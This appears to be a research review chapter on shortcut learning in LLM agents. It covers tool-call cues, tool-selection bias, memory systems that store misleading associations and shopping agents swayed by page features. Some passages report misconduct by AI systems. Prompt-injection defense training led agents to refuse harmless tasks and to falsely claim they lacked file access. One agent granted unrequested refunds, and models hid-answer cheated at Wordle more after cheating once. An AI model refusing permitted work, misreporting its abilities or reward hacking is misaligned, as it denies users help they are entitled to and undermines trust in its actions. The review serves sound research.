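An agent's prompt usually contains role instructions, a description of each tool, a template showing how to write a call, and the user's request. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured how each part influences Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With the full prompt, the model's average probability of starting with a tool call was 85% for neutrally worded coding requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss or analyze code. When the prompt contained only the template and the request, the probability was close to 100% for both kinds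 of request. The template therefore creates a strong default to call a tool, and the tool descriptions help the model decide based on the request.

Changing one verb could change whether the model called a tool. It called one when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. Gong and colleagues kept only the pairs of requests in which changing the verb had this effect, so the pairs don't show how often it happens. Like the word "current" in the earlier example, the verb is a legitimate clue but can mislead, for instance when discussing a function well requires running the code.

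According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent should instead decide whether to call a tool by considering whether it can do the calculation reliably, whether it knows the fact, and whether it can follow a long procedure without a mistake. The paper's benchmark has easy, medium and hard versions of each task, such as multiplying 235 by 48 or multiplying numbers in the trillions. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive often reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. For Qwen3-4B, each avoided call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

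Sun and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the models' internal activations to predict which tasks a model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on it. However, the probe may rely on cues that correlate with difficulty in this benchmark, such as large numbers or invented names. The probe also worked within each difficulty level, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, so it may be relying on the kind of task.

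Calling tools too often is a different problem from following a cue. An agent that searches on every task makes many unnecessary searches, but its cue effect is zero because adding or removing a tag doesn't change whether it searches.

### A tag that triggers web searches

Yang and colleagues measured the effects of several cues in the tool-use experiment introduced earlier. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web search tool and a Python interpreter, then trained it on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 math problems from DeepMath. In each training run, they attached one cue to all the factual questions and left the math problems unchanged. Training used GRPO for 30 steps and rewarded only a correct final answer.

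Two of the cues were tags at the start of the question, [REFERENCE] and [WEB_INDEX_742], the second of which looks like a label from a web index. The third was an instruction at the end of the question to put the final answer between "answer" tags. The researchers tested the agents on math problems from DeepMath and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows the results without the cue and then with it.

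| Cue in training and test | Test set | Problems with a search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| [WEB_INDEX_742] | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| [WEB_INDEX_742] | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| [REFERENCE] | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |

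Before training, these cues had an effect on searching of at most 0.4 percentage points. In agents trained on the same questions without any cue, the effect was at most 1.8 points. The large increases therefore depended on having the cue in the training data.

The [WEB_INDEX_742] result on GSM8K shows how a final-answer score can hide a shortcut. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer as a sum over the tools the agent might choose:

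$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, T)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\pi(T \mid x)$ is the probability of choosing tool $T$. If the tag affects accuracy only by making the agent search more, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{cue effect} \times \big[P(\text{correct} \mid \text{search}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no search})\big].$$

The cue effect was 39.2 points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so a search lowered the chance of a correct answer by only about 3.6 points. The agent could usually ignore the search results and solve the problem anyway. This fits the second condition in the formal definition of a spurious tool choice, which requires that the tool $T_s$ bring no advantage on the task without its cue, $x_c$:

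$$P(\text{correct} \mid x_c, T_s) \leq P(\text{correct} \mid x_c, T \neq T_s)$$

Training rewards based on the final answer also fail to penalize needless tool calls. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that tool calls rose by up to 65% as training with such rewards went on. In the tag experiment, the training set also contained no tagged math problems, so even a reward that penalized needless searches would have had no conflict cases of this kind to penalize.

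The answer-tag instruction is an exception, because accuracy fell clearly when it was present. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points, while searches rose by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the searches couldn't explain the whole drop, so the instruction must also have affected the answers in some other way.

Yang and colleagues also varied the percentage of training questions with the answer-tag instruction that were factual. On DeepMath, the cue effect was 21.7 points at 100%, 12.1 at 90%, 11.7 at 80%, zero at 70%, 1.4 at 60% and 2.1 at 50%. The researchers see a threshold between 70% and 80%, but they trained only one agent at each level. The cue carried no information at 50%, so the 2.1-point effect there gives a rough idea of the noise. More runs could put the threshold elsewhere or show a gradual rise.

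### Why code tags had little effect

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggest programming to the math problems, such as the tag [CODE] and the first line of a Python script. The agents then rarely called Python on factual questions that carried the cue, which suggests that an imbalance in the data is not enough to create a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues think this probably happened because the agent had learned to use search well but not Python. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on math. To test whether the cause was this difference in skill or the meaning of the cues, they put the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on math problems.

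| Cue suggests | Attached in training to | Largest cue effect in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Factual questions | 39.2 points, searches on math |
| Code | Math problems | 5.2 points, Python on factual questions |
| Code | Factual questions | 3.5 points, searches on math |
| Search | Math problems | 2.2 points, Python on factual questions |

The 5.2-point effect is probably not a learned shortcut, because the same line of Python had a 4.1-point effect on agents trained without any cue. A large effect appeared only when the agent improved at the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes a shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning matches the tool strengthens it.

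The evidence for the first half of this claim is weak. The experiment had two tools, each paired with one kind of task, and only one pair improved. Any other difference between search and Python could explain the result equally well. All runs used the same 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per condition.

"Competence" here could mean either the ability to use the tool or how much training reinforced its use while the cue was present. Search calls led to many new correct answers, so training probably strengthened them along with whatever preceded them. An agent that was already excellent at Python before training might gain little from further reinforcement and form no shortcut. Testing this would require agents that start with different levels of skill at the same tool.

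### A penalty for unnecessary calls

To repair the shortcut, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the reward. After each tool call, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. The total reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}),$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with one unnecessary search therefore earned 0.5, and with two it earned nothing. The judge saw the question and the tool input, and its instructions told it to assess the need for the tool, whether or not the input looked sensible.

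With the penalty, the agent almost stopped searching on math problems. On GSM8K, it searched on 0.2% of problems with or without the tag [WEB_INDEX_742], and its accuracy with the tag rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

It's less clear that the penalty taught the agent to recognize when it needs a search. Yang and colleagues report the repaired agents' results only on math, where never searching works well. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have the same search rates there. This could have happened because the training set still had no tagged math problems, so the penalty could discourage searches on tagged questions only when the judge considered a search unnecessary for a factual question. A strict judge might do that often. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the agents still search when they need to.

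Zeng and colleagues also changed the reward to balance correct answers against the number of tool calls. On math problems, this reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. They aimed to reduce overuse in general, so the result doesn't show whether a cue would still influence the remaining calls.

### Choosing among tools that do the same job

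Agents often find several tools that could do the same job, such as five weather services from different companies. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test with ten groups of five equivalent tools and 100 requests per group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared once in each position.

Their measure of tool bias compares how often a model picks each tool with an even split. For $K$ tools, where $P_i$ is the share of choices that go to tool $i$,

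$$\delta_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

Position bias, $\delta_{\text{pos}}$, applies the same formula to the share of choices that go to each place in the list. With five tools, a model that always picks the same tool has a tool bias of 0.8 and a position bias of zero. A model that always picks the first tool in the list has a tool bias of zero and a position bias of 0.8.

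| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Most of these models have averages close to 0.4, the score a model would get by following either of the two rigid rules, so the averages are more extreme than they look. In many groups of tools, a model either had a clear favorite or relied mainly on position.

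Similarity between the request and the tool's description best predicted a model's choice, but simple regressions on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. Exposure in training also affected which tool a model chose. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one tool, the tool's share of choices within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

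One repair uses a smaller model to list all the tools that could do the job, then picks one of them at random. Over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. This method removes most of the bias, but it makes sense only if the tools are equally good. If one is faster or more reliable, the agent loses the benefit of choosing it.

These models are now old, but Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found similar habits in five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, every model picked the first one in at least 92% of trials. Input field names also mattered. Renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35%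 to 51%. The name "recipient_id" may suggest that the tool takes an account number instead of an email address, so avoiding that tool isn't necessarily a shortcut.

A preference between equivalent tools can't produce a wrong choice, so a more serious test is whether the preference persists when only one tool can do the task. In the same experiment, when a user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool could do so, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it was second in the list, so position acted as a tie-breaker between equivalent tools. But when the suitable tool also had the "recipient_id" field, three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

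Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested a clearer conflict between praise in a tool's description and a limit that made the tool unsuitable. For example, a user might need to email 120 people, but the praised tool could reach only three, while the other could reach 500. In trials with numeric limits like this one, GPT-5.4-nano picked the unsuitable tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time when its description included four phrases of praise, such as "world-class". GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

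Wang separated the numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data, and the numeric limits came from a handful of applications, so the contrast needs a new test. Wang suggests the choice was harder when the limit and the request used different units or the unsuitable tool fell only slightly short. In file management, nano had to compare a 300 MB file with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, and it chose wrongly in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Praise had its largest effect in web search, where it raised wrong choices from 8% to 68%. The task there needed 15 sources, and the unsuitable tool returned only five. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

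### Sentence patterns as a sign of subject matter

The user's request can also contain cues that are harder to notice than a tag. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. If most geography questions in the training data share one template, a model may treat that template as a sign that a question is about geography.

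The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They tested the models with the original wording, synonyms, antonyms, random words in the same grammatical pattern, and paraphrases with a different pattern. They also put each fact into another subject's pattern. The table shows accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model.

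| Version of the sentence | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model did just as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so the meaning of those words had little influence on its answer. Memorized pairs such as Paris and France can't explain the whole result, because the pairs stayed the same when accuracy fell in the right-hand column. Grammar alone wasn't enough either, since accuracy with random words was low at every model size, even though the paper's best-known example is a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

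The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret as evidence of a shortcut. To avoid giving away the subject, the researchers used neutral wording, such as saying that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. This left the sentence pattern as one of the few signs of which fact to supply. A model that relied on the pattern was using one of the best clues available and may not have been ignoring a better one.

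Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using sentiment-classification prompts from FlanV2, a public training collection. When synonyms replaced words in the prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% on patterns counted as familiar and 36% on the others. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Patterns that were confusing for any other reason would therefore be counted as unfamiliar, and the model would probably do worse on them again with synonyms. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that OpenAI trained it on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models or agents with tools.

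### Training to resist malicious instructions

Agents read web pages, emails and files that may contain instructions from someone other than the user. Developers can train a model to resist these instructions by showing it examples of harmless and malicious text. If the malicious examples share surface features, the model can learn to react to those features instead of recognizing malicious instructions.

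Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this using only harmless text. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with a defense called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. In many defense datasets, the malicious text comes late in the prompt, so position is a likely cue. Adding a single word that was common in the malicious examples also raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, while adding a technical word of similar length did not.

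A needless refusal can stop an agent's task before it begins. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended and undefended models 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They recorded whether the first action was valid and whether the agent finished within ten steps.

| Model | Defense training | Valid first action | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
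| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The agent's first action is the clearest evidence of damage, because the agent had not yet read any outside text. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder. The undefended Llama model listed the files, while the SecAlign version replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for doing so. The completion rates are harder to interpret because the researchers added suspicious-looking phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs.

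A bad first step did not always ruin the task. Llama with StruQ failed on more than three quarters of its first actions but finished almost as many tasks as the undefended model, so it must often have recovered on a later attempt. Mistral with SecAlign usually didn't recover.

Li and Zhao attribute all this damage to shortcut learning, but the two defenses failed in different ways. SecAlign's invalid first actions were all refusals, which is consistent with the model having learned to treat some feature of ordinary agent prompts as a warning sign. Most of StruQ's invalid first actions were malformed tool calls, which could also mean that training had weakened the model's ability to format calls correctly. The exam-question test is stronger evidence of a shortcut because it compares refusals of harmless questions placed in different positions.

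Defense training also doesn't have to cause this damage. Meta SecAlign, a later version from Meta, scored close to the undefended Llama-3-8B on both measures, although it started from the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. All the models in the agent test had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the same training would affect the much larger models companies now use as agents.

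## Misleading associations in examples and memory

An agent can also learn a shortcut without any change to its weights, from worked examples in its prompt or records of its own past runs. Deleting the examples or records removes their direct influence. Until then, the agent can encounter the same misleading association in every task that includes them in its context.

### Examples in the prompt

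In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. Suppose a developer gives an agent four examples of tasks tagged [REF] that need a search and four of untagged tasks that don't. The tag and the need for a search are confounded in these examples, so the agent could learn to search either when a task has the tag or when it needs a search.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, review early research, which mostly tested models on single questions. They distinguish acquired shortcuts, which a model learns from examples in the prompt, from instinctive ones, which it learned in training. A model can acquire a shortcut from a word, a writing style, the position of the answer or how often each answer appears. Several studies found larger models more prone to acquired shortcuts, perhaps because they are better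 at learning new patterns. The models tested are now several generations old.

Many agents retrieve their examples automatically from a memory of past runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records and received four similar past runs with each question. Another predicted driving paths, and the third identified network attacks. The table shows their success rates under four rules for adding runs to memory.

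| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored none. To test whether wrong content was responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. The agent did better immediately, and when it stored every run, its advantage over the uncorrected version grew over time. This shows that the agent copied errors from its examples, though a wrong example can mislead an agent without containing any shortcut cue.

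### How acting on a record produces more evidence

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent that began offering refunds nobody had asked for. The case shows how an association can develop in a typical memory system.

1. **Write.** Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent grants an unreasonable refund request and gets a high rating. It records both.
2. **Store.** A memory that favors successful runs keeps the record.
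3. **Retrieve.** Another customer complains, and the system finds the record because the complaints are similar.
4. **Act.** The agent offers a refund without being asked.
5. **Write again.** If the customer is pleased, a second record links refunds with high ratings.

The misleading association arises at the first step, because the record doesn't include the rating a customer would have given without a refund. Suppose 80% of customers would give a high rating with or without a refund. After 100 refunds, a memory that keeps only successes has about 80 records, all showing a refund followed by a high rating. Refunds appear to guarantee high ratings, although they have no effect on ratings in this example. The agent also no longer handles complaints without refunds, so it never collects the cases that would correct the error. If refunds do raise ratings, the behavior is closer to reward hacking,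 which is what the paper calls it.

Many agents also condense their records into general rules, and a bad rule can outlast its own deletion. According to Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the rule shapes a run, the run enters memory, and the agent later derives a similar rule from it. They write the probability of storing another bad rule in this way as

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta .$$

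Here $q$ is the chance that the agent derives a rule from at least one run made with a bad rule in the prompt, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is also bad in that case, and $\eta$ is the chance that this bad rule is accepted into memory. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of storing another bad rule this way is 10% each time the agent derives a rule. If the old rule is deleted, the runs it influenced stay in memory, so $q$ may not fall.

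Wang and colleagues marked a rule as bad if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules descended from bad ones were more likely to be bad than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern by repeatedly retrieving the same rules, and the researchers don't claim to have shown a cause.

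They also compared agents that discarded each rule after one task with agents that stored it. Discarding the rules raised Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%. The difference includes the harm of simply reusing a bad rule, so it doesn't measure how often one bad rule led to another.

### The microwave example

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies the causal graphs described earlier to agent memory. Its household example uses the task category "heat and place", which includes tasks such as warming an egg and putting it on a table. The category causes the memory to retrieve past runs that mention a microwave, and it also makes "go to the microwave" the right action. Because the mention and the right action occur together, the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one.

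The shortcut works on heating tasks. In a conflict case, the agent might have to cool a tomato but retrieve a run in which it heated one. If it follows the shortcut, it will use the microwave, but the task requires the fridge.

The paper's definition uses one variable for both the right action and the action the agent takes, which makes its graphs harder to interpret. The paper describes the memory content as having no causal relationship to the action. That is true of the right action, which depends on the task, but the retrieved text must affect the action the agent takes, or there would be no shortcut.

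### From trajectories to causal labels

The researchers built their benchmark in four steps:

1. They split each trajectory wherever the agent reads from or writes to memory. For each step they recorded the query, the memory, the reasoning and the response, along with context such as the task type.
2. They built a causal graph. Time order ruled out arrows from later events to earlier ones, and the datasets' own rules supplied some arrows, such as one from cooling a tomato to its temperature. The PC algorithm, a standard statistical method, then removed links between variables that became independent once others were held fixed.
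3. They looked for pairs of variables that were associated but had no directed path between them, and gave each pair one of three labels.
4. They checked each pair with statistical tests and with edited trajectories, then added the misleading associations to memory records and questioned the agent.

The household tasks give an example of each label:

- **Explicit confounding.** Runs that visit the fridge first tend to succeed because both are common in cooling tasks. The correlation is 0.62 overall and 0.03 once the task type is held fixed.
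- **Unmeasured confounding.** Runs that explore in a spiral tend to succeed, supposedly because better agents do both. The memory doesn't record how good the agent was.
- **Collider bias.** The memory prefers runs of fewer than eight steps. Efficient cooling and a lucky pickup spot both shorten a run, so the spot looks connected with success.

The benchmark contains 21,972 such pairs from four datasets.

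| Dataset | Task | Source material | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in text | 1,200 trajectories | 3,359 |
| ScienceWorld | School science experiments | 191 trajectories | 6,260 |
| LoCoMo | Questions about long conversations | 10 conversations | 1,808 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 81 trajectories | 10,545 |

Time order alone can't support these labels, because it rules out a later event causing an earlier one but doesn't show that the earlier event caused the later one. The datasets' rules, where they exist, are better evidence. So are replays with one variable held fixed, which the household and science simulators allow. For conversations and shopping, a language model rewrote the trajectories instead. The shopping data also contain only 81 trajectories, so a test that finds no remaining association may have too little data to detect one.

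The label for unmeasured confounding is the weakest. The ordinary PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the researchers say they used FCI, an extension that allows for them. FCI may suggest that an unrecorded variable has an effect, but it can't show that this variable is the agent's quality. One reported check held the exploration pattern fixed and found that it still correlated with success. The check can't have worked as described, because a variable that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything.

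The published procedure also checks whether a recorded path connects the pair before it tests for a collider. Because it has already excluded pairs with a directed path, following it literally would label every pair without a recorded common cause as unmeasured confounding. The benchmark contains thousands of collider pairs, so the researchers must have used a different rule.

### Higher accuracy and more misleading answers

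The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve records by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. G-Memory and AriGraph store records as a network and follow the links between them. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. Accuracy was measured with clean memory, and the other columns show how often the agent relied on the misleading association.

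| Memory | Accuracy | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system raised both accuracy and reliance on misleading associations. Across the four datasets, Qwen gave misleading answers 7% to 21% of the time without memory and 32% to 88% of the time with it. The researchers explain that a system good at finding useful records is also good at finding misleading ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mem0 was less accurate than A-Mem on household tasks but more easily misled.

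The paper also describes unmeasured confounding as the most harmful kind in most results outside LoCoMo. This holds for all 12 combinations of memory system and dataset with Llama 4, but for only five with Qwen.

The no-memory agent is a poor baseline for these errors because it differs from an agent with memory in two ways. It has no memory system, and it never saw the misleading associations, which the researchers put only into memory records. It gave the misleading answer 10.6% of the time for other reasons, such as guessing. A fairer control would keep the memory system but replace the misleading records with equally relevant ones without the association. Another would paste the misleading records into the prompt of an agent without a memory system, to test whether the system adds anything to the effect of the text.

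Some questions also have a debatable answer key. One question is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first, and the key treats "yes" as misleading. But "yes" may be a sensible prediction for a cooling task, even though visiting the fridge first doesn't cause success.

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment with a better control. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of rules with the same scope, one right and one wrong, and gave them to Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. Qwen succeeded on 40% of tasks with the right rules, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. With the wrong rules, it completed about one task fewer than with no rules and six fewer than with the right ones.

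Memory doesn't always help on clean tasks either. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without memory answered 48.2% of the questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants. The paper's new memory method raised the score to 52.2%, but every competing memory method scored below 48.2%.

### A repair at writing and retrieval

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a repair called CAMEL, which changes how a memory represents and ranks its records. It treats the embedding $h$ of a record as the sum of its own content and the context in which the agent wrote it. Records from the same step share that context, so CAMEL subtracts the average $\mu$ of the records already written in the step:

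$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu$$

It stores a record only if the record adds something new, whether or not the run succeeded. This avoids the collider bias that storing only successful runs can create.

At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions $v_1, \dots, v_L$ in which embeddings vary more between steps than within them, and treats these as signs of context. It then sorts the retrieved records by

$$\sigma = \operatorname{median}_{\ell}\,|\langle v_\ell, \tilde{h}\rangle|,$$

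with the lowest values first. The agent still receives all the retrieved records, including any misleading ones, but in a different order. The method needs no extra calls to a language model.

Two details could limit the repair. The average starts at zero in each step, so the first record is stored unchanged, and the first record's whole embedding, including its content, is removed from the second. More importantly, context can make a record useful. In the microwave example, the shared context includes the task type, which could distinguish heating records from cooling ones, so removing it could make the right records harder to find.

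The reported results for CAMEL are implausibly regular. With Qwen and Mistral, CAMEL has the same effect in all 32 combinations of model, memory system and dataset. Accuracy rises by 7.6 points, and misleading answers fall by 19.0 points for explicit confounding, 19.3 for unmeasured confounding and 18.4 for collider bias. Most of the Llama 4 results show the same four differences. Separate experiments on shopping and household chores would not normally agree to a tenth of a point, especially when the standard deviation between runs is often several points. Until someone reproduces these figures, they are not good evidence that CAMEL works. The results for unrepaired memory come from the same experiments and also need replication.

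### Other agents that repeated stored errors

Other studies have found agents misled by their own records. *STRATA* (2026) describes a ScienceWorld task in which an agent had to find a living thing. A memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. The agent scored −100 in one configuration and −80 in another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Adding links that mark records as opposites raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that memories with only a surface resemblance to the task led coding agents to make wrong assumptions.

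Stored experience may also encourage reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it and memory carried over between games. The models cheated much more often after they had cheated once. But the models that cheated once may already have been more inclined to cheat. Clearing the memory in half of the runs after the first instance of cheating would show how much memory contributes.

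*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's own mistakes can also lead to further mistakes within a single run. Showing the model only recent turns reduced the effect, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the effect as independent of model size but absent when models reason before answering. That is encouraging for current reasoning models, but it applies to the history of one run, not to memory carried between tasks.

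A stronger model can still carry a wrong assumption from one task to the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) followed Claude Opus 5 through a series of unfamiliar games, in which it kept notes and wrote scripts. In one game, the action that brought two markers together on level four had the opposite effect on level five, and the effect reversed again on level six. In all three runs, the model wrongly reused the level-four direction on level five. In one run, it corrected the stored value, then reused that value on level six, where it was wrong again. In the other two, it rewrote its scripts so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and on level six it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

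## Web pages, screens and robot scenes

When agents browse web pages, operate a desktop or control a robot, the shortcut cues are things on the screen or in the robot's surroundings, such as the star rating on a product page or the objects on a table.

### Which product goes in the cart

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how features of a product page influence shopping agents. Its system, ABxLab, intercepts and edits a web page before the agent sees it, so the researchers can change one feature without changing the rest of the page.

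The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to its cart. Both products came from the same category, with ratings within 10 percentage points of each other and prices within 50%. For each of 50 product pairs, the researchers tested ten persuasive lines, such as "This product is a best seller!" They put each line under the first product's title, the second's or neither, which made 1,500 trials per model. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the prices of those pairs to be equal too. In all, they tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

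The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being the agent's choice.

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added line | Added line, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
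| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Human participants | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

Many of the models behaved as if they had a ranked list of rules: take the higher rating, then the lower price, then the product with the persuasive line. When the researchers made the prices equal, the agents no longer clearly favored the product that had been cheaper. They were therefore responding to the price itself and not to some other trait that cheap products share.

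GPT-4.1 Nano instead chose mainly by viewing order. Viewing a product first raised its chance of being chosen by 88.8 percentage points, while ratings and prices had almost no effect. This is a clear shortcut, because the order of two browser tabs has no bearing on which product is better. Most other models also responded to order when the ratings were equal, usually favoring the second product, but their behavior was more like the tie-breaking seen among equivalent tools.

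### When a rating is good evidence

The other effects are harder to judge because the user in these trials stated no preferences, so neither product was the correct choice. Choosing the cheaper of two products with equal ratings is sensible. A higher rating is some evidence of quality, although Cherep and colleagues cite research finding that ratings often track objective quality poorly.

The persuasive lines also differ in how much useful information they give a buyer. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, and a recommendation from Wirecutter, a product-review site, is useful if it is genuine. These two lines had the largest average effects. But when ratings and prices were equal, all ten lines shifted the agents' choices, including the one that only described the product as a limited edition.

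Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible to these cues than people. Their 30 human participants made 50 choices each, and only the persuasive lines had a statistically significant effect. However, strong individual preferences can cancel out in an average. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average price effect would be zero. Repeated runs of one model are more like repeated choices by one shopper than choices by a group, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between agents and people.

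Two further results help to distinguish weighing evidence from following a rule. In a separate set of product pairs, the size of a price or rating difference had little influence on most models' choices, which suggests that they noticed which product was cheaper or better rated but not by how much. The six models given a description of the user, however, changed their behavior a great deal. The persuasive lines lost nearly all their effect when the user distrusted experts, and they decided almost every choice when the user valued expert advice. A fixed shortcut would have had the same effect under both descriptions. The agents did overreact, though, because one stated preference tended to outweigh everything else, even though a user on a tight budget, for example, may still care whether the product works.

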